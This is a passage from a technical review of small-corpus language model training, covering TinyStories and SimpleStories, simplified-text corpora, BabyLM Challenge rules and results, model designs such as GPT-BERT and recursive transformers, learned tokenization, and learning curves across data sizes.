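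Stories that people write for children are predictable too, so machine authorship can't be the whole explanation. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports that both TinyStories and a set of human-written children's stories have lower entropy rates (average unpredictability per token) than other kinds of text.

Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick also generated sports reports, news and short histories with difficult vocabulary. Small models learned to write each kind coherently but did much worse when given the opening of another kind of text. Only the two sets of children's stories were similar enough for some of the skill to carry over. Many of the three- to five-token sequences in the small models' output were new, so the models had not simply memorised their training text.

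The failures outside the training material suggest that these corpora are easy to learn from in large part because they cover a narrow range of text. A more direct test would be to train one small model on all the generated genres together. If its output remained coherent, a uniform style would be the better explanation, but Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick did not try this.

### What SimpleStories changed

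If repetition makes the stories easy to learn, a more varied collection should be harder to learn. SimpleStories, which Finke and colleagues generated with GPT-4o-mini, partly tests this. Their prompts specify the first letter of each story and the part of speech of its first word, so that stories differ from the start. The prompts also give a topic, a theme, a writing style and a narrative feature instead of three random words, with concepts such as "Betrayal" and "Long-Term Thinking".

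In TinyStories, 28% of stories contain "there was a little" and 17% contain "a little girl named". In SimpleStories, "took a deep breath" is the only four-word phrase that occurs in more than 5% of stories. SimpleStories also has stock phrases, such as "felt a spark of" and "felt a rush of", but each is much rarer. Finke and colleagues also looked for the 100 most common sequences of six parts of speech in each collection. Every TinyStories story they examined contained at least one of these, compared with 89% of stories in SimpleStories.

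GPT-4o-mini rated the new stories far more varied in content and style, with no significant difference in simplicity. Their average reading level was only half a school grade higher, at 3.1 compared with 2.6.

Small models trained on SimpleStories still wrote coherent stories, so the repetitive openings of TinyStories are evidently unnecessary. It is harder to tell whether the added variety helped, because the models also had a better-suited tokenizer and their grader was a GPT model, from the same family as the one that wrote their training stories. SimpleStories is still a collection of short, simple stories, much narrower than web text.

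### Ordinary text in simpler words

In *Emergent Abilities in Reduced-Scale Generative Language Models*, Muckatira, Deshpande and colleagues (2024) simplified the vocabulary of the training text without using another model to write it. They searched a large collection of ordinary text for passages in which no more than 1.5% of the words fell outside the 21,036 different words in BabyBERTa's corpus of speech to children. This left 22 billion tokens, just over half of them from books.

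A model with 165 million parameters, trained on this text for one epoch, averaged 64% on eight tests restricted to the same vocabulary. Pythia 1B, an ordinary model six times as large, averaged 62%. On the unrestricted versions of the tests, the smaller model averaged 56% and Pythia 61%.

The smaller model's lead comes entirely from two tests. It scored 83% against Pythia's 68% on COPA, which involves choosing the more likely cause or effect of an event, and 79% against 50% on RTE, which involves judging whether one sentence follows from another. All the models' RTE scores are close to multiples of one fourteenth, so filtering the test to the smaller model's vocabulary may have left as few as 14 questions. If so, its lead on RTE is only four questions. Pythia did better on grammar, scoring 83% against 76% on BLiMP, even though that test used only words in the smaller model's vocabulary.

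GPT-4 also graded the models' continuations of simple stories. The 165-million-parameter model scored about as well on grammar and creativity as an ordinary model of 410 million. This gain is useful but much smaller than the one from TinyStories, which let a model of 8 million parameters outscore one of 774 million. The comparison is loose because the testers and prompts differ, but a simple vocabulary seems to explain only a small part of the TinyStories result.

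Velasco and Roque (2025), in *Rethinking the Role of Text Complexity in Language Model Pretraining*, simplified the sentences as well and kept the range of subjects wide. They had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite 2 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, one paragraph at a time, in simpler words and shorter sentences. The rewritten corpus has 1.71 billion tokens and about half as many different words as the original. They trained models of 28 to 500 million parameters for one epoch on either the original or the rewritten text.

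After fine-tuning on seven language tasks, models trained on the original and simplified text differed by less than 1 point on average at every size. Their BLiMP scores were also within about 1 point. Without fine-tuning, models trained on the original text did better on some tests. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the 500-million-parameter model scored 41% when trained on the original and 34% when trained on the simplified version. Models trained on the original were also better at tracking objects through a passage at four of the six sizes. Simplifying the text may have removed some detail.

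The simplified corpus has easy words, short sentences and a single machine author, yet even the smallest model got no clear benefit from it on these tests. This makes the narrow range of subjects in TinyStories look more important. But Velasco and Roque did not have their models write anything, and TinyStories had its largest effect on fluent writing. They did find that the simplified text was easier for small models to predict, since prediction error rose less on it than on the original as models got smaller.

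Simplified text may be more useful as an addition to the original text. *Beyond Repetition* (Roque and Velasco, 2025) compares training on the original corpus twice with training on the original and a simplified version once each, mixed together. At 256 million parameters, mixing raised the fine-tuning average from 73.9 to 75.7 and the tracking score from 30.1 to 35.0, but hardly changed the BLiMP score. At 124 million parameters, mixing raised the fine-tuning average by only 0.2 points. Training on all the simplified text first raised it by 0.5 points, though this order was worse than mixing for the larger model.

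The experiment did not include text reworded at the original level of difficulty, so the larger model may have benefited from training on the same content in different words, whether or not those words were simpler.

### Mixing stories into a small general corpus

A narrow corpus could still be useful as part of a broader one. For the second BabyLM Challenge, Theodoropoulos and colleagues replaced half of BabyLM's mixed corpus with TinyStories, keeping the total number of words fixed. They trained the same type of masked model on each mixture with the same amount of compute.

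| Training text | BLiMP | BLiMP supplement | EWoK | GLUE tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 million words of BabyLM | 62.8 | 63.7 | 51.2 | 71.0 |
| 5 million BabyLM, 5 million stories | 62.6 | 60.7 | 51.5 | 71.2 |
| 10 million words of stories | 59.8 | 54.2 | 52.2 | 67.0 |
| 100 million words of BabyLM | 64.0 | 67.6 | 47.3 | 74.0 |
| 50 million BabyLM, 50 million stories | 65.5 | 65.6 | 47.2 | 71.0 |
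| 100 million words of stories | 61.2 | 63.2 | 48.0 | 70.6 |

The supplement covers further grammatical patterns, and the GLUE column gives the average score after fine-tuning on ten tasks, most of them about meaning. With 100 million words, the mixture gained 1.5 points on BLiMP but lost 2 on the supplement and 3 on the GLUE tasks. With 10 million words, it lost 3 points on the supplement, and its other scores barely changed. EWoK tests basic knowledge of the world, but all the models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, so their scores don't show whether stories help.

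The plain BabyLM corpus gave the highest average over the four columns at both sizes, though at 100 million words the best mixture with extra model-written endings came within 0.1 points of it. Stories alone did worst at both sizes. Paraskeva and colleagues also found lower grammar scores for models trained only on TinyStories.

### The text behind the teacher

The word counts in these experiments leave out the text used to train the model that generated the stories, often called the teacher model. Llama 3.1 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens before it generated the billion tokens of LlamaTales-GRE, or 15,000 tokens for every token available to the small models. OpenAI hasn't said how much text GPT-4 was trained on. Their training let the teachers produce grammatical, plausible and well-organised text, so the small models didn't have to learn from anything messier. An estimate of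 how much text a system needs to learn English from scratch should therefore include the teacher's training data.

BabyLM's rules on training data have become looser. *Call for Papers* (Warstadt, Choshen and colleagues, 2023) limited two of the first challenge's three tracks to ready-made corpora of 10 and 100 million words. *The 2nd BabyLM Challenge* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2024) let entrants build their own corpora within the same word limits, which allowed Theodoropoulos and colleagues to use stories written by GPT-4. They did not let Claude's marks influence how many stories they used, because that would have broken the data limits. However, every story came from a model trained on far more text than those limits allow. *Qwenfant* (2026) describes a more recent entry that improved on its baseline by having a pretrained model summarise BabyLM's English text and translate it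 into Dutch and Chinese.

Children also learn from teachers who have heard far more language than they have, so TinyStories can still show what a small model is able to learn from suitable text. But it can't show that a few hundred million words of naturally occurring language would be enough, because children's parents have not read trillions of words and no adult designs every sentence a child hears.

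The objection matters much less to someone who wants a cheap, useful model. The teacher already exists, and its training cost is spread over everyone who uses it, so the person building the small model pays only for generating the text and training on it. Finke and colleagues could train any of their story models on one data-centre graphics card in 12 hours. The saving depends on the teacher writing the language well. For languages that large models write badly, generated stories may be poor training text, and people would have to write or collect the text themselves.

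Generated text doesn't always bring in outside knowledge. Bunzeck and Padovani describe a system by Räsänen and Kocharov that trains a GPT-2-type model only on adults' speech from CHILDES, then uses it to generate more speech of the same kind. All the information in the new text comes from the original transcripts and the model's design, so the original word count remains accurate.

Several of the field's main results involve no text generated by a larger model. They include BabyBERTa's grammar scores, ToddlerBERTa's improvements on them, and the comparison of child-directed speech with Wikipedia in three languages. Muckatira and colleagues' filtered text also contains none, though at 22 billion tokens it is a large corpus for this field. Most entries in the restricted tracks of the first BabyLM Challenge should also have used none, but Theodoropoulos and colleagues mention one 2023 entry,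 Baby's CoThought, that broke the limits by having a large model rework sentences into paragraphs.

These results, which include the 10-million-word model that completed simple sentences after training on real speech to children, cover grammar, understanding and short pieces of writing. The very small models that write coherent stories of several paragraphs all learned from text generated by a larger model.

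## Which changes to models and training help when text is scarce?

Developers who have little text and don't want to add stories generated by a larger model can still change the network or its training task. Most of the evidence on such changes comes from the BabyLM Challenge, in which research teams compete each year to train the best model on a fixed number of words. Much of the early progress came from training on the same text hundreds of times. The organisers limited repetition in 2025, and in matched comparisons under that limit, most new methods have improved scores on grammar tests by no more than about four points.

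### The challenge and its limit on repetition

The two main tracks are Strict, with 100 million words, and Strict-Small, with 10 million. According to Choshen and colleagues' call for papers, the larger official corpus for 2026 has 28.4 million words from CHILDES, 25.5 million from children's books, 21.8 million from film subtitles, 15.3 million from Simple English Wikipedia and about 8 million from conversations between adults. Entrants may use other text instead.

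In the first two years of the BabyLM Challenge, teams could repeat their text as often as they liked. The organisers noticed in 2024 that entries with more passes over the corpus scored higher, and in 2025 they limited training to ten times the word budget, counting repeats. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that unlimited repetition is unlike a child's experience and favours teams with more computers. The rule doesn't limit computation, so a team can still use a larger network, do more calculation on each word, or make hundreds of trial runs before the final one.

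The challenge used to have separate tracks for models that train on images and for models that get feedback from a larger model. The organisers merged both into the main tracks in 2026. No entry with images had beaten the organisers' baselines, and no entry with feedback had beaten the models in the Strict track.

### LTG-BERT and ELC-BERT

The most successful networks in the challenge descend from LTG-BERT, a masked language model that researchers at the University of Oslo developed for a corpus of 100 million words of British English. It combines several earlier improvements to BERT:

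- BERT adds a token's position to its meaning in a single set of numbers. LTG-BERT keeps them apart, so it can calculate separately how much one token matters to another because of what it is and because of how far away it is.
- It hides runs of neighbouring tokens together. If a program hides only "laces" in "shoelaces", the model can guess it from "shoe" and learns little about the rest of the sentence.
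- Its layers contain gates, which are learned values that control how much of each calculation passes on to the next step.
- It rescales the numbers inside each layer both before and after the main calculation, which keeps training stable.

ELC-BERT, from the same group, won both text tracks in 2023. It changes how layers pass on their results. In an ordinary transformer, the type of network behind all these models, each layer adds its output to a running total. If y₀ stands for the original tokens and y₁, y₂ and so on for the outputs of the layers, layer n receives

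input(n) = y₀ + y₁ + … + yₙ₋₁.

ELC-BERT gives each earlier output a weight that it learns during training:

input(n) = a₀y₀ + a₁y₁ + … + aₙ₋₁yₙ₋₁,

where the weights are never negative and add up to 1. Every layer has its own set. Layer 5 might take 60% of its input from layer 4, 30% from layer 1 and 10% from the original tokens (invented figures), while layer 6 uses a different mixture.

In *GPT or BERT*, Charpentier and Samuel (2024) compare both networks with GPT-BERT, their winning entry of 2024. The table also includes the organisers' baseline for that year, which uses the LTG-BERT design.

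| Network | Words | BLiMP | BLiMP supplement | GLUE tasks | EWoK |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Organisers' LTG-BERT baseline | 10 million | 60.6 | 60.8 | 60.3 | 48.9 |
| LTG-BERT | 10 million | 80.6 | 69.8 | 74.5 | – |
| ELC-BERT | 10 million | 80.5 | 67.9 | 75.3 | 51.0 |
| GPT-BERT | 10 million | 81.2 | 69.4 | 76.5 | 54.6 |
| Organisers' LTG-BERT baseline | 100 million | 69.2 | 66.5 | 68.4 | 51.9 |
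| LTG-BERT | 100 million | 85.3 | 76.6 | 77.9 | 56.0 |
| ELC-BERT | 100 million | 85.8 | 76.8 | 78.3 | 56.3 |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million | 86.1 | 76.8 | 81.5 | 58.4 |

ELC-BERT's learned weights make little difference. At 10 million words it scores slightly worse than LTG-BERT on both grammar tests and slightly better on the GLUE tasks, and at 100 million it leads by half a point or less on all of them. Charpentier and Samuel tested the idea more directly by removing a looser version of the weights from GPT-BERT. This lowered the BLiMP score by 1.3 points but slightly raised the scores on EWoK and MNLI, a large test of whether one sentence follows from another. The weights also made training almost one and a half times slower.

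The largest gap in the table is 20 points on BLiMP at 10 million words, between two models with the same basic design. Charpentier and Samuel think the organisers' baselines scored low mostly because they had shorter training runs. They trained their own 100-million-word entry, GPT-BERT, on about 31 billion tokens. When the organisers retrained GPT-BERT in 2025 under the new limit of ten passes, it trained on 1.6 billion tokens, so the original must have made roughly 190 passes over its data. The 10-million-word version made nearly 1,000 passes if its batches were the same size. Repetition also accounted for most of ToddlerBERTa's gains.

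*Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser, 2026) reports that the retrained versions of GPT-BERT scored 71.7 and 79.3 on BLiMP at the two budgets, compared with 81.2 and 86.1 for the originals. Some of the fall comes from the different training text and from scoring the new versions left to right, which doesn't suit GPT-BERT as well. Still, grammar scores from 2023 and 2024 are a poor standard for judging later entries, which are allowed to repeat their text only ten times.

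### GPT-BERT's two kinds of prediction

Causal models learn from nearly every word, while masked models learn from fewer words but use the words on both sides of each hidden word. GPT-BERT trains one network both ways, which is difficult because the two kinds of model output their predictions at different positions. In "The girl put her wet shoes by the door", a causal model reads as far as "her" and predicts "wet" at that position. A masked model predicts "wet" at the position where the word is hidden.

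In GPT-BERT, Charpentier and Samuel moved the prediction of each masked token one position earlier. If "wet" follows "her" and is hidden, the model predicts it at the position of "her", as a causal model would. The output at every position therefore predicts the next token, so masked and causal prediction can share all their parameters. Training only has to switch between complete text, where the network can't look ahead, and text with masked tokens, where it can.

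They then varied the ratio of causal to masked examples. When the network could use the text on both sides of a word, one causal example to every seven masked ones gave the best BLiMP score, and the final model used a ratio of one to fifteen. Replacing one sixteenth of the examples in purely causal training with masked ones raised BLiMP by 4.2 points. That comparison favors the mixture, because the test let both networks see later words, which a purely causal network never learns to use.

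Once a model trains on both causal and masked prediction, the exact proportions matter less. When tested by filling gaps, the organisers' 100-million-word baselines of 2025 scored 62.0 on language tasks with mostly causal training, 62.7 with equal shares and 63.0 with mostly masked training. The mostly masked version dropped to 57.8 when tested by predicting from left to right.

GPT-BERT's winning entries were also trained on different text from the earlier winners. A third of it came from the BabyLM corpus, a third from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and the rest from Cosmopedia, a set of textbook-like passages and stories generated by a language model. In tests at 10 million words, using only BabyLM's text lowered the BLiMP score by 0.2 points, MNLI by 1.6 and EWoK by 2.0. The outside text probably accounts for some of GPT-BERT's lead on tests of meaning, but hardly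 any of its grammar score. Training on Cosmopedia alone hurt grammar, lowering BLiMP by 7.1 points.

The 2025 baselines trained only on the official corpus and made only ten passes over it. GPT-BERT still did better than every 100-million-word entry that year, so its success doesn't depend on web pages or unlimited repetition.

### Hiding harder words, or more of them

Ordinary masked training hides tokens at random, whether or not the model still has anything to learn from them. After a few passes, a model can easily restore "the" in "shoes by the door", and hiding it again teaches the model little. AMLM, by Edman and Fraser, tracks which tokens the model already predicts well and hides the difficult ones more often. In this example, it would hide "shoes" more often and "the" less often.

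Masked diffusion hides a different share of the tokens from one passage to the next, whereas BERT always hides about 15%. A diffusion model may train on one passage with a tenth of its tokens missing and another with nine tenths missing. The task resembles BERT's when there are few gaps, but when there are many, the model has to reconstruct the passage from a handful of words. Training across this range also lets the model write text by starting from a completely hidden passage and filling in some of the gaps at each step until none remain.

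In 2025, AMLM won the award for language tasks among models trained on 10 million words, and a diffusion model by Kosmopoulou and colleagues won among those trained on 100 million. The table gives the main results from Charpentier and colleagues. The human-likeness score combines tests such as how well a model predicts the time people take to read a word and whether it learns words in the same order as children.

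| Model | Words | Language tasks | Human-likeness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-BERT baseline, mostly masked | 100 million | 63.0 | 18.5 |
| Masked diffusion, language-task winner | 100 million | 58.4 | 12.6 |
| CLASS-IT, human-likeness winner | 100 million | 52.9 | 20.4 |
| GPT-2 baseline | 100 million | 55.4 | 17.1 |
| AMLM, language-task winner | 10 million | 58.3 | 8.4 |
| GPT-BERT baseline, equal shares | 10 million | 57.3 | 13.4 |
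| MoEP, human-likeness winner | 10 million | 53.2 | 31.5 |
| GPT-2 baseline | 10 million | 49.1 | 19.8 |

The winner at 100 million words scored 4.6 points below a baseline from the previous year's competition. At 10 million words, AMLM beat the best GPT-BERT baseline by one point. Curriculum learning was again the most popular approach, but none of the winners relied on it.

AMLM's lead is also narrow because it depends on one test. AMLM averages 56.0 across the five tests that Gülbahar and colleagues list, and the mostly causal GPT-BERT averages 54.4. But AMLM leads by 9.6 points on Entity Tracking, which asks what is in a box after a series of moves, and without that test GPT-BERT would be slightly ahead. Entity Tracking is an unreliable measure at this scale, since GPT-BERT does better on it after training on 10 million words than on 100 million.

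The challenge results don't isolate the effects of harder targets or diffusion, because each entry differs from the baselines in several ways at once. A fair test would be to train the same network design separately with each way of hiding words, keeping everything else the same.

### Learning from small teachers

Baby Llama, an entry by Timiryasov and Tastet from 2023, uses distillation, in which a student model learns from the predictions of other models as well as from the text. Suppose the text continues "The girl put her wet" with "shoes". Ordinary training rewards the student only for predicting "shoes". A teacher might give "shoes" 30%, "hair" 25% and "coat" 10% (invented figures), which tells the student that the other two words would also fit. The student's penalty combines both sources:

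penalty = a × (error on the actual word) + (1 − a) × (difference from the teachers' average prediction),

where a is a number between 0 and 1.

Baby Llama distills a student model from teachers trained on the same small corpus, so the teachers bring in no outside text. In most distillation, the teacher has seen far more training data than the student. *Different Corpora, Different Skills* (2026) reports a rerun of the method on 10 million words of the 2026 corpus, with teachers of 360 and 705 million parameters and a student of 58 million. The student scored 70.2 on BLiMP with distillation and 68.8 without it. It also beat both teachers, which scored 68.9 and 69.1.

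The 1.4-point gain comes from one run of each version. Distillation made almost no difference on three other tests, and the Entity Tracking score fell from 27.4 to 16.4, below the 20% expected from guessing. Distillation also takes more computation than training the student alone, because it requires training the two larger models first.

Under the 2026 rules, a teacher's training words count toward the student's total if the student uses the teacher's probabilities. This excludes distillation from a commercial model.

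### Using the same layers again

Using more computation normally means adding layers or widening them, which adds parameters. When text is scarce, the extra parameters can make a network memorise its training data. Recursive (or looped) transformers avoid this by running the text through the same layers several times. A single layer used 16 times does as many steps of calculation as 16 separate layers, with about a sixteenth of the layer parameters.

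Gülbahar and colleagues combined this idea with a smaller vocabulary table. Their tokenizer has 32,768 tokens. In a network that represents each token with 384 numbers, the table for reading tokens needs 12.6 million parameters (32,768 × 384), and the table for predicting them needs the same number. Together they take up over 60% of a 41-million-parameter model. A "factorised" table stores 192 numbers per token and converts them to 384 with a small extra calculation, which reduces each table to 6.4 million parameters.

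Every model trained for ten passes over the data, and the results are averages of three runs. LAMBADA tests prediction of the last word of a passage, and the score here is how often the right word is among the model's first five guesses. COMPS tests knowledge of the properties of things.

| Model | Parameters | Words | BLiMP | COMPS | LAMBADA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 41 million | 10 million | 69.0 | 52.9 | 12.9 |
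| Ordinary, factorised tables | 29 million | 10 million | 70.1 | 52.6 | 12.5 |
| Recursive, factorised tables | 28 million | 10 million | 71.0 | 53.0 | 13.5 |
| Ordinary | 1.22 billion | 100 million | 79.7 | 60.7 | 50.0 |
| Recursive, factorised tables | 124 million | 100 million | 80.1 | 58.7 | 47.0 |
| Recursive, large | 404 million | 100 million | 80.7 | 60.3 | 50.8 |

At 10 million words, factorised tables and recursion each add about a point on BLiMP. At 100 million, a recursive model matches the grammar score of an ordinary model with ten times as many parameters, but scores lower on knowledge of the properties of things. Reusing its layer more often helped at first, but the average score was best at 16 uses and slightly lower beyond that. When Gülbahar and colleagues gave ordinary models the same amount of computing by training them for more passes over the text, the models' scores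 fell.

Their ordinary models perform well enough to make some of the specialised designs look less impressive. The one with 1.22 billion parameters scores 79.7 on BLiMP, while the mostly causal GPT-BERT scores 79.3 under the same limit. GPT-BERT is only a tenth of that size, but careful training settings evidently give a plain causal model much of the benefit of a specialised design. The organisers' GPT-2 baseline, which many entrants use for comparison, has simple settings and scores about five points lower.

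In *Loop Before You Leap*, Hotta, Kobashi and colleagues (2026) trained three models of each design on 100 million words. Their looped model, which runs its input through the same 12 layers four times, scored 76.2 on BLiMP. An ordinary 12-layer model with the same number of parameters scored 75.2, a difference that could easily be chance. An ordinary model with 48 separate layers, which needs as much computation per sentence as the looped model, scored 70.8.

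The 48-layer model predicted its training text much better than the 12-layer one, so it had probably memorised more. On this evidence, looping is a safer way to use extra computing than adding layers, but it improves only slightly on the small model it starts from. Extra width may do less harm than extra depth, since the best ordinary model in Gülbahar and colleagues' 100-million-word experiments was very wide and had 12 layers.

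Hotta and colleagues hoped that looping would help a model learn from pictures. They replaced half the text with image captions and gave the model a summary of each image. BLiMP scores fell by about 3.8 points for both ordinary and looped models. A looped model trained on the same captions without the images scored even lower, so the drop comes mainly from the change of text and how the program grouped it. The images seemed to recover almost two points, but the uncertainty is large enough that they may not have helped.

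### Learning where to divide words

A tokenizer fixes the model's vocabulary before training starts, mostly based on how often sequences of letters occur. It may or may not split "jumping" sensibly into "jump" and "ing", and a model trained on little text has few examples to help it overcome a bad split. In *Subword Segmental BabyLMs*, Meyer (2026) let models learn how to split words while learning to predict the text.

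The method considers many divisions at once. The four letters of "dogs" allow eight, including "dogs", "dog" + "s" and "do" + "gs". The model calculates a probability for each and adds them up:

P(dogs) = P("dogs") + P("dog") × P("s" after "dog") + … over all eight.

Suppose "dog" + "s" contributes 0.006, the whole word contributes 0.001 and the other six divisions together contribute 0.0005. Training increases the total from 0.0075. Since "dog" + "s" supplies most of the total, it also gets most of the increase, so useful divisions grow stronger. To keep the calculation manageable, pieces have at most five letters, and each prediction depends on the preceding letters rather than on how the model divided them.

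Meyer applied the method to GPT-2 and to DeBERTa, a masked model from which LTG-BERT took its separate treatment of position. The "zero-shot" scores are averages over six tests, including BLiMP, without fine-tuning. The arrows run from the score with a fixed tokenizer to the score with learned divisions.

| Design | Words | BLiMP | Zero-shot average | Fine-tuning average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
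| GPT-2 | 100 million | 74.7 → 78.2 | 50.6 → 50.8 | 67.8 → 67.1 |
| DeBERTa | 100 million | 74.0 → 78.2 | 49.4 → 53.7 | 70.9 → 70.4 |
| GPT-2 | 10 million | 65.2 → 68.8 | 46.5 → 47.2 | 63.8 → 66.6 |
| DeBERTa | 10 million | 63.8 → 64.7 | 46.6 → 46.5 | 63.1 → 63.9 |

A gain of 3.5 to 4.3 points on BLiMP in three of the four cases is large for this field. The DeBERTa results are more trustworthy because Meyer trained that baseline with a matching network, whereas the GPT-2 scores come from the organisers' simple baseline. The extra parts that score the divisions also add parameters. At 100 million words, the advantage disappears after fine-tuning. Training the DeBERTa version also took about five times as many compute hours.

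The models learned some meaningful parts of words, such as "ing" and "s", but the GPT-2 version also divided "jumping" into "jumpi" and "ng". Their divisions matched linguists' more often than random ones would, but less often than those of a program built for the task.

A simpler alternative is to give the model single letters. *Qwenfant*, the entry that summarises and translates its training text, does this for the 2026 multilingual track, which covers English, Dutch and Chinese within 100 million words. This raised its English zero-shot score from 59.0 to 60.9 and its Dutch score from 56.5 to 58.6, but did not help with Chinese, in which one character is often a whole word or a large part of one.

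Most of Qwenfant's progress came from an easier change, joining the corpus's many short lines into passages of up to 512 words, which raised the overall average from 39.5 to 45.8. Adding summaries and translations raised it to 48.5, and a larger network with a vocabulary of single letters raised it to 50.2. Joining the lines lowered the English zero-shot score by 2.4 points but raised the fine-tuning score by about 12. The drop fits Opper and colleagues' finding that models learn more grammar from single lines than from blocks. Tasks that involve comparing sentences or reading a passage seem to need the longer text.

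### The first Chinese challenge

Networks and training methods that work for English may not work as well for other languages. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (Song, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate competition that limited training text to 102 million Chinese words but not how often models could repeat it. The eighteen teams had to start from random parameters and could not distil from large existing models. The organisers averaged three scores: language understanding, knowledge of how written characters look and sound, and how well a model's internal values predict brain scans of people reading or listening.

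The winning team, BabyDragon, trained a 104-million-parameter DeBERTa model for 60 passes over its training data. The model had to predict both hidden words and their pinyin, the standard spelling of Chinese pronunciation in Latin letters. The team also added 6.8 million words of facts about characters, such as which ones sound the same or which components they contain. It used rules to generate these facts from dictionaries and other reference data.

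BabyDragon scored 61.5 overall and 91.6 on the character tests, where the organisers' small BERT baseline scored about 52. Its language-understanding score of 60.0 was close to the baseline's 57.7 and slightly below that of the fourth-placed team. It therefore won because of the character tests, which closely resemble the added facts. The model learned to recognise pairs of same-sounding characters that weren't in those facts, but it could reliably analyse a character's shape only if the facts had covered it.

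A much smaller DeBERTa model, with 14 million parameters, had the best language-understanding score, 61.0. Its developers trained it on short texts first and gradually raised the maximum length, which added 1.3 points compared with training without this schedule.

BabyDragon's team also tried adding GPT-BERT-style causal prediction, which lowered their scores. They suggest that causal training detracts from gap-filling and brings no benefit when all the tests let the model use the text on both sides of a word. No team entered a mixed model, and 13 of the 18 ranked entries belonged to the BERT family. GPT-BERT's advantage in English may therefore depend partly on the tests.

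### Compact restatements and the 2026 leaderboard

The 2026 BabyLM workshop was scheduled for late October at the EMNLP conference in Budapest. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) recorded the public Strict-Small leaderboard on 8 September. The leaderboard lists submissions to the site and is separate from the workshop's awards.

| Entry | Overall | Language tasks | Human-likeness |
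| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qiushi Engine, second model | 42.25 | 53.15 | 4.10 |
| Qiushi Engine, first model | 42.02 | 52.86 | 4.08 |
| WWM curriculum | 41.80 | 52.97 | 2.71 |
| RecGPT-10M | 41.53 | 52.40 | 3.46 |
| BabySteps | 40.86 | 53.59 | −3.72 |

The overall score is the average of seven language tests and two tests of human-likeness. BabySteps did best of these entries on the language tests but lost its lead on the human-likeness tests. The language scores aren't comparable with those of 2025 because the set of tests has changed.

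Qiushi Engine is an AI system that carries out research on its own. A team at Zhejiang University gave it goals, computing power and requirements for each stage, and it searched the literature, prepared the data, wrote and ran the experiments, and decided what to try next. Its final models are DeBERTa-style masked language models with about 36 million parameters.

One of its main ideas was to put a passage next to a shorter version of the same content, a "compact restatement". When the program hides a word in the restatement, the model can look for the answer in the original. Take this invented pair:

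- After lunch, Tom took the key out of the drawer and put it in the blue box by the window.
- Tom moved the key from the drawer to the blue box.

If "moved" is hidden, the model can't copy it from the first sentence, as it could with an exact repetition, so it has to infer the word from the description of taking something out and putting it elsewhere.

The original text and its restatement both count towards the word budget, so shorter restatements leave room for more pairs. The system shortened its restatements and fitted 12,155 pairs instead of 10,094 into the same 423,520 words, about 4% of the corpus. An average pair has 22 words of original text and 13 of restatement. In a matched comparison over seven tests, the version with shorter restatements was 0.8 points behind after 20 million words of training but 1.3 points ahead after 70 million, so a short trial run would have led to the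 wrong choice.

A further experiment tested whether restatements teach a model to use its context. The researchers measured how much the original passage helped a model predict words that appeared only in the restatement. Training on restatements raised this benefit by 0.80, in units of training loss, over a baseline model trained without the extra pairs, while training on exact repetitions lowered it by 0.81. A rise of 0.80 means that the original passage multiplies the probability of the right word by about 2.2 times as much as it does for the baseline. Both effects shrank considerably when the two passages were too far apart to fit in the model's context together, which is good evidence that the pairing matters and not just the additional text.

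The second model continues the training of the first with a harder task. The program hides more of the words around a target, so the model has to use more distant clues, but penalises it only for selected words. A further penalty keeps its predictions on ordinary text close to those of the first model. Two runs of this method scored 42.25 and 42.23 overall, compared with 42.09 and 42.12 for ordinary training from the same starting point. Yang, Zhu and colleagues count the text used for the further penalty separately, so the comparison isn't quite equal. The new method accounts for only about 0.15 points of the second model's 0.45-point lead over the next team. The first model was already 0.22 points ahead, and ordinary further training would have added a little less than 0.1.

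## Which abilities need millions of words, and which need billions?

How much text a model needs depends on the ability. The best methods for small corpora have mainly raised scores on grammar tests, and models trained with them often do no better than guessing on tests of world knowledge or everyday physics. The most direct evidence comes from experiments that trained the same type of model on corpora of different sizes, the largest 30,000 times the size of the smallest.

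### Learning curves from one million to 30 billion words

Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2021), in *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, tested 12 RoBERTa models trained on Wikipedia and self-published books, three each at 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They also tested the public RoBERTa-base, trained on 30 billion words, and untrained networks with random parameters.

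Two of their five methods examine the model's internal numbers. In classifier probing, the researchers freeze the model, take its numbers for a word such as "walk", and train a small separate network to predict from them whether the word is a noun or a verb. If the small network succeeds on new sentences, the model's numbers contained that information. The small network can also learn part of the task by itself, so the untrained models are needed for comparison. Ten such tasks cover parts of speech, sentence structure, who did what to whom, and what a pronoun refers to.

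The other internal method, minimum description length, measures how easily the small network can find the information. The researchers split the labelled examples into 11 portions. Each label in the first portion counts as one bit. For every later portion, a network trained on the earlier ones predicts the labels, and each label counts as −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the network gave that label. A label given a probability of 90% adds 0.15 bits to the total and one given 50% adds a full bit, so the total is low only if the network learns the task from few examples.

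The remaining methods are BLiMP, LAMA and SuperGLUE. LAMA has over 50,000 fill-in-the-blank statements, like "Marie Curie was born in ___", and scores only the model's first guess. SuperGLUE tests language understanding after fine-tuning, and Zhang and colleagues used five of its tasks.

| Test | Where the improvement comes |
| --- | --- |
| Probing, sentence structure | 90% of it by about 10 million words |
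| Probing, meaning | mostly by 100 million, with a slight rise afterwards |
| Description length | mostly below 100 million |
| BLiMP | mostly between 1 million and 100 million |
| LAMA, facts | fastest after 100 million |
| Probing, commonsense pronouns | between 1 billion and 30 billion |
| SuperGLUE | fastest after 1 billion, and still rising at 30 billion |

The percentages come from fitted curves of the form

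score(n) = P∞ − (P∞ − P₀) × e^(−α·n^β),

where n is the number of words, P₀ is the score without pretraining, P∞ is the limit the curve approaches, and α and β set its shape. A model has made 90% of the possible improvement when α·n^β reaches 2.30, because e^(−2.30) is 0.10. For the ten probing tasks together, this happens before 20 million words. SuperGLUE scores are still climbing at the largest corpus, so the limit of that curve is a guess and a percentage of it would mean little.

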